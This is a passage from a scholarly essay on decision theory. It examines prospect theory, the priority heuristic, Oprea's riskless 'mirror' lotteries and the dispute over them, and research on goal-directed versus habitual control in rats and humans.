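Within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under either option. Under independence, the chooser should ignore them, and without them the two choices are identical. Savage gave the common answers when he first saw the problem, then changed one of them after laying out the tickets this way. Only the layout of the lotteries had changed, so how people handle the numbers seems to matter.

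Theorists have proposed many alternatives to expected utility that fit such choices. Some still assume that people weight and add, but change what people weight. Others drop the weighting and adding.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is the best-known alternative of the first kind. It makes two changes to expected utility.

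The first change is a value function that applies to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, rather than to total wealth. Each extra dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. The second change is a weighting function w, which replaces each probability with a decision weight. It gives small probabilities of a prize too much weight, and large ones short of certainty too little.

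In the 1992 version, the weight of a gain depends on its rank among the possible gains. It equals w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting more). Kahneman and Tversky's estimates from that year give weights of about 0.19 for a 10% chance, 0.20 for 11% and 0.91 for 99%. Suppose $5 million is worth 1.3 times as much to someone as $1 million. In Allais's first choice, her $5 million has a weight of 0.19 and her $1 million a weight of 0.91 − 0.19, or 0.72:

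value of the gamble = 0.19 × 1.3 + 0.72 × 1 = 0.967

This is less than 1, the value of the certain million, so she declines the gamble. In the second choice, the chance of $5 million is worth 0.19 × 1.3, or 0.247, and the chance of $1 million is worth only 0.20, so she gambles. With the true probabilities in place of the weights, she would have gambled both times. Her choices differ because losing the prize on ticket 100 takes 0.09 off the total weight when it turns a certain prize into a 99% chance, but only 0.01 when it turns an 11% chance into a 10% chance.

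If we read this as an account of thinking, people have to do more work than under expected utility. They have to transform each probability and outcome, then do the same multiplying and adding that Bernoulli's version required.

### The priority heuristic

Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic in 2006 as a rule that people might really follow. A heuristic is a simple rule for choosing that ignores part of the available information. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, set out its steps for two gambles that each have two possible gains:

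1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the option with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the option whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the option with the higher maximum gain.

The rule produces Allais's pattern without any weights. In the first choice, the minimum gains are $1 million and nothing. The difference is more than a tenth of $5 million, so the chooser takes the certain million at step 1. In the second choice, both minimum gains are nothing. Their probabilities, 89% and 90%, are too close to settle the choice at step 2, so at step 3 she chooses the gamble with the chance of $5 million.

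Someone who maximises expected value would choose $150 for sure over a 5% chance of $2,000, because the gamble's expected value is $100. Someone who follows the priority heuristic would first compare the minimum gains, which differ by $150, less than a tenth of $2,000. They would then compare the probabilities of those minimum gains, 100% for the sure option and 95% for the gamble, and find that the 5-point difference is also too small to decide the choice. Finally, they would compare the maximum gains and take the gamble.

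With the 1992 estimates, prospect theory also predicts the gamble. A 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.132, and the value of a gain is the dollar amount raised to the power 0.88. The gamble is therefore worth 0.132 × 803, or 106, and the $150 is worth 82. Both rivals thus predict a different choice from expected value, but an observer who sees someone gamble can't tell whether that person weighted the chances and multiplied or compared the two maximums.

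For simple offers like these, the heuristic is Chooser B's rule with a different fraction. If the sure sum is at least a tenth of the prize, step 1 selects it. If it is less, steps 2 and 3 both favour the gamble, whatever the chance of winning. B also ignored the probability, but drew the line at a quarter. Applied to every choice, the heuristic would give absurd results, such as taking a one-in-a-million chance of $2,000 over $150. Brandstätter and colleagues avoid these by saying that people use it only when neither option is better in every respect and neither has an expected value at least twice the other's.

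The researchers who proposed the rule tested it on 260 problems in four collections. According to Pachur and colleagues, it predicted the majority's choice better than three models that weight and add, including prospect theory, and better than ten other heuristics. But when Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur tried to predict what each individual would choose, prospect theory did better. Testing a rule against the majority's choice can also hide its errors about individuals. If 60% of people gamble on a problem and 40% do not, a rule that predicts gambling counts as correct on that problem, although it is wrong about 40% of the people.

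### Looking for the steps

The heuristic was meant to be judged as a process model, and it makes unusually definite predictions about how people search for information. If the sure sum in the last example were $300, a chooser would stop after comparing the minimums. At $150, she has to consider two more reasons, so she should take longer. She should also compare the same feature across the two options instead of reading through one option at a time.

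Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen looked for these signs in 2008 by recording what people looked up before choosing. Of the 28 tests that Pachur and colleagues count in that study, 11 came out in the predicted direction, three came out in the opposite direction, and 14 were not statistically significant. Johnson and his colleagues concluded that the heuristic fails to predict the main features of people's search. In the same year, Benjamin Hilbig found that the features people are supposed to consider one at a time affected their choices jointly. A year later, Shahar Ayal and Guy Hochman reported that response times, choices and confidence fitted compensatory models better, in which a good feature can make up for a bad one.

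Pachur and colleagues, including all three inventors of the heuristic, objected that no model fits search data perfectly, so the fair test is whether a rival fits better. They worked out numerical predictions for the heuristic and for weighting and adding. When the heuristic settles a choice at step 1, a person using it should read everything once and then go back to the two minimum gains, so that four of her ten looks fall on minimum gains and two on maximum gains. Someone who weights and adds should give 25% of her looks to each kind of information.

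In their first experiment, the heuristic predicted the direction of search better than the weighting-and-adding model did. The number of looks at each item was inconsistent with both models, and depended mainly on how similar the two options were, which is not a factor in either. A second experiment suggested that people relied more on the heuristic when the problems were difficult and made more trade-offs when they were easy. Pachur and colleagues infer that people may have a toolbox of strategies. That is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the original claim that one rule covers most risky choices, and the toolbox theory is testable only if it also predicts which strategy people will use.

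Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, tested the heuristic more directly by varying the quantities that should trigger each step. Fifty students each made 32 choices between imaginary bets on horses. One pair built to his recipe, before he added small random amounts, would look like this:

| | Good result | Bad result | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse A | 50% chance of €70 | €20 | €45 |
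| Horse B | 10% chance of €47 | €30 | about €32 |

The minimums differ by €10, which is more than a tenth of €70, so the heuristic selects B without using the probabilities. In problems of this type, the students took the riskier horse about 87% of the time. When Fiedler reduced the gap between the probabilities from 40 points to 5, the figure fell to about 61%, although the heuristic predicts no change. Overall, the heuristic predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance.

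Some of Fiedler's problems had expected values too far apart for the heuristic to apply, though his analysis accounted for this. He also asked students to name a price for each bet they chose, which he admits might have encouraged them to calculate. Neither point explains away the pair in the table, where A's expected value is well under twice B's. People seem to notice when a good prize is likely, even when a simple rule would let them choose before considering it.

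### Who is entitled to say "as if"?

Behavioural economists often criticise expected utility theory for its unrealistic picture of the mind. Camerer and George Loewenstein wrote in 2004 that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the actual causes of behaviour. *As-If Behavioral Economics* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2010) argues that most of behavioural economics fails this test as badly as the theory it was supposed to replace.

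Prospect theory is their first example. They think very few people would defend its steps as a realistic description of how anyone chooses a gamble. They see it as the latest stage of a "repair program". The first theory was that people maximise average winnings. People's choices in the Petersburg game contradicted it, and Bernoulli repaired it by transforming the sums of money, which produced expected utility theory. Choices in Allais's problems contradicted that theory in turn, and Kahneman and Tversky repaired it by transforming the probabilities as well. At each stage the theorists adjusted the formula to fit the choices and kept the weighting and adding, without studying how people choose.

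Berg and Gigerenzer extend their complaint beyond gambles to models of generosity. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained generosity in experiments by adding two terms to a person's utility function, one for being ahead of others and one for being behind. When someone shares money equally, an economist estimates that these terms have some weight, then attributes the sharing to "social preferences". Berg and Gigerenzer call this barely more than circular. Because extra parameters always improve a model's fit to data already collected, they want economists to fix the parameters on one set of data and then use the model to predict another.

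This is a fair demand, but a model could meet it by predicting choices well and still be wrong about how people think.

Moscati agrees that prospect theory is an as-if model, but argues that the heuristics are too. To find out whether the priority heuristic applies, a person would have to compare the two expected values, which is the calculation the heuristic was meant to spare her. She would then have to work out a tenth of the largest prize and compare it with a difference between payoffs. Moscati says we don't notice ourselves doing any of this. Other heuristics can be just as laborious. To use one of them, the chooser must average every payoff in every lottery, count how many payoffs in each lottery exceed this average, and take the lottery with the most. The very simple rules, such as picking the lottery with the best worst outcome, explain few of the choices people make in experiments.

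He also objects that if people transform probabilities into decision weights themselves, as prospect theory might suggest, they must know the true probability and then knowingly use a distorted version of it. This objection seems hasty. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer, and a 5% chance may likewise feel larger to her than she knows it is.

A complicated formula can also describe the result of a simple process, as the fielders' gaze rule and the evidence-accumulation models showed. Moscati replies that claims about unconscious processes are only stories, because nothing supports them except the choices they account for. But decision times and eye movements are evidence too, and they have already counted against some of these claims. Contrary to Moscati's verdict, Johnson's and Fiedler's results suggest that the priority heuristic was a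 genuine claim about process and that much of it is false.

Moscati does not think being an as-if model is a fault. He defends a limited form of antirealism, the view that a scientific theory can be good without truly describing what we can't observe. He accepts that people have minds, and that economists should use words like "preference" and "utility". But he denies that a model's success in fitting choices is a reason to believe its mechanism exists. He calls this position "as-if mentalism".

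On this view, a mechanism can still help to explain behaviour. An economist who assumes that losses weigh more than gains can reason that shoppers will object more to a surcharge for paying by card than to losing a discount for paying in cash, even if the prices are the same in both cases. The assumption helps her organise her thinking and work out what a shop might do, whether or not people have a value function in their minds. Moscati compares decision theory to quantum physics, where several respectable theories give different accounts of what underlies the same observations. He allows that this might change if, say, neuroscience gave the field a single foundation.

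He concludes that economists should stop recommending their favourite model as the one that captures real psychology, and instead compare models on fit, simplicity and ease of use. This suits an economist who wants to predict purchases, but not someone who wants to know whether people distort probabilities. A 2024 experiment approached that question in an unexpected way.

### Lotteries with the risk taken out

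The fourfold pattern is part of the main evidence for prospect theory. People typically value a 10% chance of winning $25 at more than its average of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average of $22.50. Their attitude to risk reverses with losses. They would pay more than $2.50 to escape a 10% chance of losing $25, but less than $22.50 to escape a 90% chance. The usual explanation is that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

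Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern appears even without probabilities. His participants valued sets of 100 boxes, each containing a sum of money. In one set, 10 boxes contained $25 and 90 were empty. Under the lottery rule, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays its contents, which gives a 10% chance of $25. Under the other rule, the experimenter opens all 100 boxes and pays the average, which is always $2.50. Oprea calls this second version the lottery's "mirror". It looks the same and requires much the same information, but it carries no risk, so valuing it at anything except $2.50 is a mistake.

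The main group of 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, in random order. For each one, they went down a list and chose, on every row, between the boxes and a sure sum that rose by a dollar per row. The row where they switched to the sure sum showed what the boxes were worth to them.

People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, was about 80% as strong. Oprea measured loss aversion by asking how large a gain people wanted before they would accept an even mix of that gain and a $10 loss. Someone who wants at least $18 would refuse a gain of $16, which in the mirror means refusing a certain $3 (half of $16 minus half of $10).

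People who deviated more in the direction of the classic patterns on the lotteries also tended to do so on the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Three-quarters of the participants said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both. Simplifying the arithmetic by using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. With university students and stakes five times as high, both patterns persisted but were weaker in the mirrors than in the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in the mirrors, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

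Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity, meaning how hard it is to work out what something is worth. On his account, people given a list of sums of money and proportions avoid the effort of combining them properly and use a rough shortcut instead, and they do much the same whether or not the proportions are probabilities. If he is right, an economist who fits prospect theory's weighting function to people's choices may be measuring their shortcuts more than their feelings about risk.

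### Were the participants confused?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and drew a very different conclusion, which Simonsohn presented on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Before the valuations, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery paid and four about how a mirror paid, and 75% of them got at least one wrong. Among those who got all eight right, the median valuation of the mirrors was their expected value, while the median valuations of the lotteries largely followed prospect theory.

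The reanalysis also found that 21% of participants were incoherent, for example by valuing a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance of $25. The figure in earlier published studies was about 3%. Even among participants in the reanalysis who had made no errors on the questions, 12.4% were incoherent.

Confusion could produce the fourfold pattern in two ways. Some people may have taken the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered more or less at random, and random answers drift towards the middle of the scale. Suppose three-quarters of participants value every mirror correctly and the rest pick any sum between nothing and $25, which averages $12.50:

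| Mirror | Correct value | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes with $25 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| 90 boxes with $25 | $22.50 | $20.00 | $22.50 |

The averages look as if people overweight a 10% chance and underweight a 90% chance, although nobody in this example weighted probabilities. Random answers would also create a correlation between the two tasks, because someone who is inattentive to the lotteries is probably inattentive to the mirrors too.

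In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea points out that the critics made two changes at once, dropping three-quarters of the participants and switching from averages to medians. On average, the participants with no errors still misvalued the mirrors in the direction of prospect theory, and by a statistically significant amount on every task. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors remained similarly strong in this group.

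Oprea also denies that the questions measured confusion. He wrote them to train people, who could keep guessing until they got each one right. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half as people went through them. Only 12% of all errors were both on the last question and of the kind a person would make by mistaking one payment rule for the other. People who made more errors in training later showed stronger patterns in both lotteries and mirrors. Confusing a mirror with a lottery might explain the pattern in mirrors, but it can't explain why the same people also valued lotteries further from their averages. Oprea thinks low effort explains both.

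Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defended the use of medians. When he drew repeated samples from the data, the median for most of the mirrors was the same every time. He added that far more people gave answers near the median than near the average. For the mirror with 10 full boxes, only about 3% of people answered near the average. He now prefers to count how many people show each pattern, and the lotteries and mirrors differ by that measure too.

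Oprea's best point about the averages is that about three-quarters of people's mistakes go the way prospect theory predicts. But random answers would also err mostly in one direction. The correct value for 10 full boxes is $2.50, and 90% of a scale from nothing to $25 lies above it, so most random answers would be too high. For 25 full boxes, 75% of the scale lies above the correct value. The direction of the mistakes is therefore not enough to distinguish a shared shortcut from careless guessing.

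Both sides agree that noise can imitate probability weighting and that past researchers paid too little attention to it. A careless guess is also one way of avoiding a difficult valuation, so Oprea can count it as a response to complexity. The two sides still disagree about how much noise affected the decades of experiments behind prospect theory. The rate of incoherent answers is important here because it comes from the valuations themselves, not the training questions. If Oprea's participants were several times as erratic as earlier ones, their mistakes are a poor guide to how much of the earlier evidence came from mistakes.

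Simple choices between two options would help settle this, since random answers there would push the results towards an even split, not towards what prospect theory predicts. The evidence so far conflicts. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices about mirrors and lotteries. Wu ran a similar experiment with different instructions and found large differences between the two. His participants took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when facing lotteries, as prospect theory predicts, but not when facing mirrors. Even so, only about half of them preferred the 10% lottery to its average payout.

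### What the mirrors could refute

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but rejects the inference from it. If people treat riskless mirrors as prospect theory says they treat lotteries, he argues, this supports the theory. A pattern can be a property of risky choices even if it also appears elsewhere. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were confined to risk, and derived them from general facts about perception, such as the way we judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what we are used to. They didn't think the patterns were rational either, and wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences".

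Part of this dispute is about the word "preference." Oprea says in a footnote that he uses it only for a ranking that reflects what is really good for a person. Economists more often use it for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, including any mistakes. Wakker thinks it was already well known that the fourfold pattern isn't a preference in Oprea's sense. Oprea's results do nothing to show that it isn't one in the more common sense. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says that he did not set out to reject prospect theory, which has always been a descriptive theory whose subject was left unclear.

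Wakker is right that the formula survives, but the mirrors are a bigger problem for anyone who reads it as a series of mental steps. A person valuing a mirror has no probabilities to transform, so if the same curve fits her answers, its fit to her lottery choices can't show that she transforms probabilities there. She may be misjudging proportions of any kind, drifting towards the middle of a scale, or guessing. Each of these would differently affect how long she takes, how consistent she is from one day to the next, and how her answers change when the scale does. Oprea found, for instance, that changing the method of asking for valuations altered people's answers about four times as much as removing the risk. We would not expect that if people had a stable weighting function in their heads.

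### Prediction without a mechanism

If economists follow Moscati's advice and compare models only by fit and convenience, the best model might be one that doesn't explain how people choose. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented such a model, Centaur, in the *Nature* paper *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained a large language model made by Meta further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than established psychological models did. It also did well on some experiments that differed from those in its training data.

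Centaur has no value function, decision weights or stopping rule that a psychologist could extract and test. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics called it a model without a theory. They showed that it could repeat strings of digits far longer than any person can remember, so the process behind its answers lacks one of the best-known limits on human thought. By Marr's test, which compares systems by their errors, Centaur differs from people on harder tasks, though it agrees with them on many ordinary choices.

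Such a model may still be useful to people who want a mechanism. If Centaur predicts a set of choices much better than the priority heuristic does, those choices contain some regularity that the heuristic misses. A psychologist can look at the problems where the gap is widest and try to work out what people were doing. She will then need evidence about their search, timing or mistakes to test her answer.

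## Can expected-utility theory describe one mental process among several?

Most of the models discussed so far give a single account of how people choose. But psychologists who study animal learning have long held that at least two processes control behaviour, and expected utility theory may describe only one of them. In his slides *Is Decision Theory Really Agnostic about Processes?*, Butterfill points out a tension in using the theory to define one process when it is supposed to be neutral about processes.

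Dickinson calls this process goal-directed. The animal has some representation of what an action leads to and how much that outcome is worth to it now. In a habitual process, rewarding an action strengthens a link between the situation and the action, and eventually the situation triggers the action by itself. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this principle the Law of Effect. The link contains no information about what the reward was.

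Dickinson's definition of the goal-directed process mentions utility but does not specify how an animal combines the value of an outcome with its expectation of getting it. Butterfill adds that the animal combines them to maximise expected utility. This resolves the tension if, as he argues, decision theory is a model that scientists can interpret in several ways. It remains open whether his interpretation is true of any animal, which psychologists have mostly investigated by changing how much an outcome is worth to the animal.

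### Pellets that made rats ill

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they then gave the rats pellets followed by injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats refused to eat the pellets. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever and counted how often they pressed it. The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats could work out that pressing now had a bad result only by combining two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are nasty.

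Adams reported in 1982 that the result depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less if the pellets had made them ill. Rats that had earned 500 pellets and been made ill by them would no longer eat them, but still pressed about as much as rats with no reason to dislike the pellets.

Even moderately trained rats did not stop pressing altogether. Butterfill, in *Decision Theory and Habitual Processes*, asks why illness reduced the pressing at all if it was a habit, and why any pressing remained if it was goal-directed. Dickinson answers that both processes contribute to the same behaviour. He also cites brain damage as evidence that they are separate. Lesions in one area of a rat's prefrontal cortex disrupt goal-directed behaviour, and lesions in a neighbouring area disrupt habits.

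Dickinson suggests that long practice can make the connection between pressing and food less clear to an animal because, once it presses at a high, steady rate, it no longer experiences what happens when it doesn't press. It therefore stops getting evidence that the food depends on pressing.

The effect of training on rats is less regular than Adams's results suggest. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training with variable delays between rewards. After eating their fill of the food, only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less for it. The insensitivity after 2 days conflicts with the simple view that behaviour starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with practice.

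### Stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with programs that learn from reward, makes the contrast more exact. The usual stand-in for a habit is a "model-free" program, which stores a value Q for each action and updates it after each result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and α is the learning rate, which controls how far one result moves the stored value Q. Suppose a pellet is worth 1, α is 0.1 and Q starts at zero. The first pellet raises Q to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After n pellets, Q is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is almost exactly 1 by the hundredth pellet.

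Suppose illness changes the value of a pellet to −1. The program hasn't pressed the lever since the change, so Q stays at 1. A "model-based" program instead stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when it needs to choose. If pressing always brings a pellet, the value it calculates for pressing changes from 1 × 1 to 1 × (−1) as soon as the pellet's value changes.

| Stage | Stored value of pressing | Planned value of pressing |
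|---|---|---|
| After training | 1.00 | 1 |
| After illness away from the lever | 1.00 | −1 |
| After pressing for one bad pellet | 0.80 | −1 |
| After pressing for seven bad pellets | −0.04 | −1 |

If doing nothing is worth zero, the planner stops pressing immediately, while the program with stored values learns to stop only after seven bad pellets.

Adams's test provided no pellets, so r was zero. Q would fall to 0.9 after one press and 0.81 after two, but it would fall just as fast in a program whose pellets had never become unpleasant. A program that used only stored values would therefore be insensitive to devaluation after any amount of training. Its Q would also be practically the same after 100 pellets as after 500. We need some reason why control passes from planning to stored values to explain the difference between Adams's two groups.

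*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) proposes that the reason is time. Planning is more accurate but slower. Early in training, the stored values are uncertain, so planning is worth the delay. Later they become more certain, and planning would rarely change the choice. In a simulation of Adams's experiment, the agent had to press a lever and then enter a food tray to earn a reward of 1, which later became −1. Like the rats, it adjusted to the change after moderate training but not after extensive training.

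Psychologists look for both kinds of learning in people with the two-step task. In a simplified version, option A leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time. Option B does the reverse. Each screen sometimes pays a reward. Suppose a woman values both options and both screens at 0.5. She chooses A, happens to land on the blue screen, and wins a reward of 1. If her learning rate is 0.5 and she only updates the stored value of A, it rises to 0.75 and she chooses A again. If she plans, she raises the value of the blue screen to 0.75 and recalculates:

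value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

She then switches to B, although she has just won after choosing A, because B is more likely to take her back to the blue screen.

People's choices in this task tend to mix both patterns. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, discuss three studies that compared its results with those of devaluation tests. People who planned more in the two-step task also adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but people who relied more on stored values were no worse at adjusting. The task therefore seems to measure something like goal-directed control, but its model-free score may not measure habit at all.

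### Can experimenters train people into habits?

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people could form habits much as Adams's rats did. Their participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

De Wit and her colleagues made five attempts to produce habits through extra practice, including two close repetitions of Tricomi's experiment:

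| Task | How the outcome lost its value | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | Experimenter disconnects one wrist's electrodes | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | Experimenter removes one earpiece | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| Pressing keys for coins | A "stock market crash" makes some coins costly | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
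| Pressing keys for M&Ms or Fritos | Participant eats one snack freely | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms or popcorn | Participant eats one snack freely | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In all five experiments, participants responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and extra training did not reliably weaken this effect. In the shock experiment, for example, they cut their responses by an average of 74% for the disconnected wrist and 2% for the other. Participants still sometimes pressed for devalued outcomes, especially in the snack experiments.

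These failures don't show that people have no habits. de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took an average of 66 days to form, so three days may be too few. They also cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. In most of the five experiments, participants had to choose between two responses, and rats trained with such a choice remain goal-directed even after long practice. People may also form habits in the laboratory but override them.

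Two other teams later repeated Tricomi's experiment, one of them across several laboratories, and neither found an effect of extra training. In both studies, most participants hardly reduced their pressing for the devalued snack, and both teams concluded that a single day of training was enough to form habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They suggest that many of these participants still wanted the snack, since someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms may be happy to earn some for later.

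They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly reduced their pressing for that outcome. The other 36, who adjusted less, also rated the outcome as more pleasant than the rest did, perhaps because they had misunderstood the instructions. A larger share of students adjusted after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what we would expect from habit learning. If the students who kept pressing still thought the outcome was worth having, they may have been maximising expected utility, with utilities different from those the experimenter assumed.

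A different test keeps the reward attractive but changes how pressing a key affects the chance of getting it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing first raised that chance and later lowered it. People with three days of extra training reduced their pressing as much as those with less training.

Experiments that rush people have produced stronger evidence of habits. In experiments by Robert Hardwick and others, participants learned which response went with each picture and were later told that some of the pairings had changed. When they had very little time to respond, they often gave the old response. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested whether time pressure has the same effect when an outcome loses its value. Participants played a character called Sam, who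 contacted organisations by phone or by bicycle in order to meet people or see nature. They trained for 1,440 trials over six days. One group then learned that two organisations had changed how they preferred to be contacted, and another learned that Sam had become bored with either people or nature.

In the group with changed pairings, old responses were most common when people had only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, and about 28 percentage points less common when they had more than 1.1 seconds. Responses for the boring outcome did not fall with more time, although they did fall slightly on a measure that allowed for people's general readiness to respond. Participants had also begun to forget which organisation led to which outcome. Their average score on a memory test fell from 93% to 79% over the training period, and those who remembered less tended to make more errors after devaluation.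 Someone who presses because she has forgotten what she will get has a false belief, and pressing can still have the highest expected utility given that belief.

Butterfill cites a 2010 experiment as evidence that habits dominate when people are stressed. But Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues found no such effect in two experiments with 129 people (*No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, 2025).

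### Butterfill's argument from habit

The notes *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?* use habits to argue against one of decision theory's philosophical uses. Jeffrey offered his version of the theory as an elucidation of subjective probability and utility, or roughly of what belief and desire are. Butterfill argues that this is inconsistent with three other claims:

1. Decision theory elucidates belief and desire.
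2. The beliefs and desires in question are those in the goal-directed process, which maximises expected utility.
3. Habits dominate some actions.
4. A habit and the goal-directed process can favour different actions.

If the last three claims are true, some actions do not maximise expected utility. Butterfill thinks the elucidation assumes that an agent's actions do maximise it, so he concludes that the first claim is false.

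An overtrained rat illustrates the conflict. If a pellet is worth −1 to the rat and pressing the lever brings a pellet, then pressing has an expected utility of −1. Doing nothing has an expected utility of zero, but the rat still presses. Butterfill also imagines a case in which the two processes are so finely balanced that sometimes one determines what the agent does and sometimes the other does, while the agent's preferences stay the same. The expected utilities stay the same too, so they can't explain why the agent acts differently.

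A behaviourist about preference could reply that the rat prefers pressing, since it presses, and assign the act of pressing its own utility. This would describe the rat's behaviour but hide the difference between a rat that presses because it wants pellets and one that presses out of habit. Anyone who uses decision theory to characterise the goal-directed process needs to draw that distinction.

The argument is better supported for rats than for people. Many human participants who seemed to act out of habit may have wanted the outcome or forgotten what it was, and neither would make the third claim true. The rushed responses to changed pairings are better examples, since participants had learned the new pairings before the test and got them right more often when they had time. But these errors, made within half a second in a video game, show only that habits can interfere with what someone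 is trying to do, not how often this happens in decisions about jobs or insurance.

In slides with the same title, Butterfill considers several replies to his objection. One comes from Davidson, who held that the laws of decision theory define what it is to be rational and are not generalisations about how all agents behave. Another is that the theory is a good enough approximation, since habits usually lead to much the same actions as planning would. Butterfill thinks both replies concede the point, because they defend using the theory to describe an ideally rational agent or to predict actions, and he objects only to using it to say what beliefs and desires are.

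He is right that habits don't rule out using the theory to predict choices, but they do limit it. The approximation should be worst just after an outcome changes in value, such as when a familiar product turns out to be harmful, and an economist might particularly want a forecast then.

### Do habits maximise expected utility in their own way?

Butterfill finds another reply more promising. In Marr's terms, expected utility theory might describe what planning and habit both compute, though they compute it in different ways. Each process takes shortcuts and so makes characteristic mistakes. On this view, people's actions need not always maximise expected utility, as long as the processes behind them have the function of maximising it.

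The learning rule gives this reply some support. Suppose that 80% of presses bring a pellet worth 1. A planner who knows this values pressing at 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. The stored value goes up after each pellet and down after each miss, and over many presses it also hovers around 0.8. In stable surroundings, the two methods lead to the same choice, and looking up a stored value is quicker. The overtrained rat would then be choosing correctly from its stored values, but its value for pressing would be out of date.

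But this reply makes it harder to say what beliefs and desires are. We can't tell from a stored value of 0.8 whether it came from an 80% chance of something worth 1 or from the certainty of something worth 0.8. Only the planner keeps probability and utility separate, so that one can change without the other. If the theory describes what both processes compute, we can't use it by itself to show that one of them uses beliefs and desires and the other does not. Butterfill accepts part of this objection, saying that an account of belief and desire would also need at least some idea of how the processes work.

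### Does the goal-directed process maximise it?

One could instead limit the theory to the goal-directed process and drop the assumption about actions in general. Habits, like sneezes, would then fall outside the theory and would not count against it.

Butterfill worries that, on this reply, both processes seem to involve preferences. The goal-directed process uses them to select an action, but something must also make an outcome rewarding enough to strengthen a habit. If the same preferences play both roles, decision theory describes only one of those roles, and so gives at most a partial account of what preferences are. If each process has its own preferences, the two sets might conflict. Butterfill imagines having habitual processes that love bananas and hate chocolate, whatever he himself prefers.

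An account of only one mental process might be good enough. We can explain what a map is by describing how people use it to find their way, even if some people also hang maps on walls. It would be a more serious problem if each process had its own preferences, because we would need to know which set counts as what the person wants. This question doesn't arise in the learning models above, because they assume the same pellet value for planning and for training the stored value.

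A more basic problem is that the goal-directed process may not maximise expected utility, as the second claim says it does. Devaluation experiments show that moderately trained rats use what they know about the outcome and its current value, but not that they multiply this value by a probability. A rat that avoided any action leading to something nasty would also press less after getting ill, as would one that added a score for likelihood to a score for value. Experimenters would have to vary both the chance of an outcome and its value to tell these possibilities apart.

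If expected utility theory is wrong about the goal-directed process, another theory might describe it better. Butterfill mentions the many alternatives developed after expected utility theory failed, but asks whether they can also explain what belief and desire are. He also considers the more radical view of the psychologist Nick Chater, who argued in *The Mind is Flat* (2018) that there is no fact about how, deep down, we want to balance risk against reward, and so no hidden preference for researchers to discover. Adams's moderately trained rats are some evidence against extending this view to every kind of preference. They became averse to the pellets in one setting, and the aversion changed what they did in another, without any new experience of pressing for them. But their behaviour gives no reason to think that they also had an attitude to risk.

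## Do players reason their way to an equilibrium?

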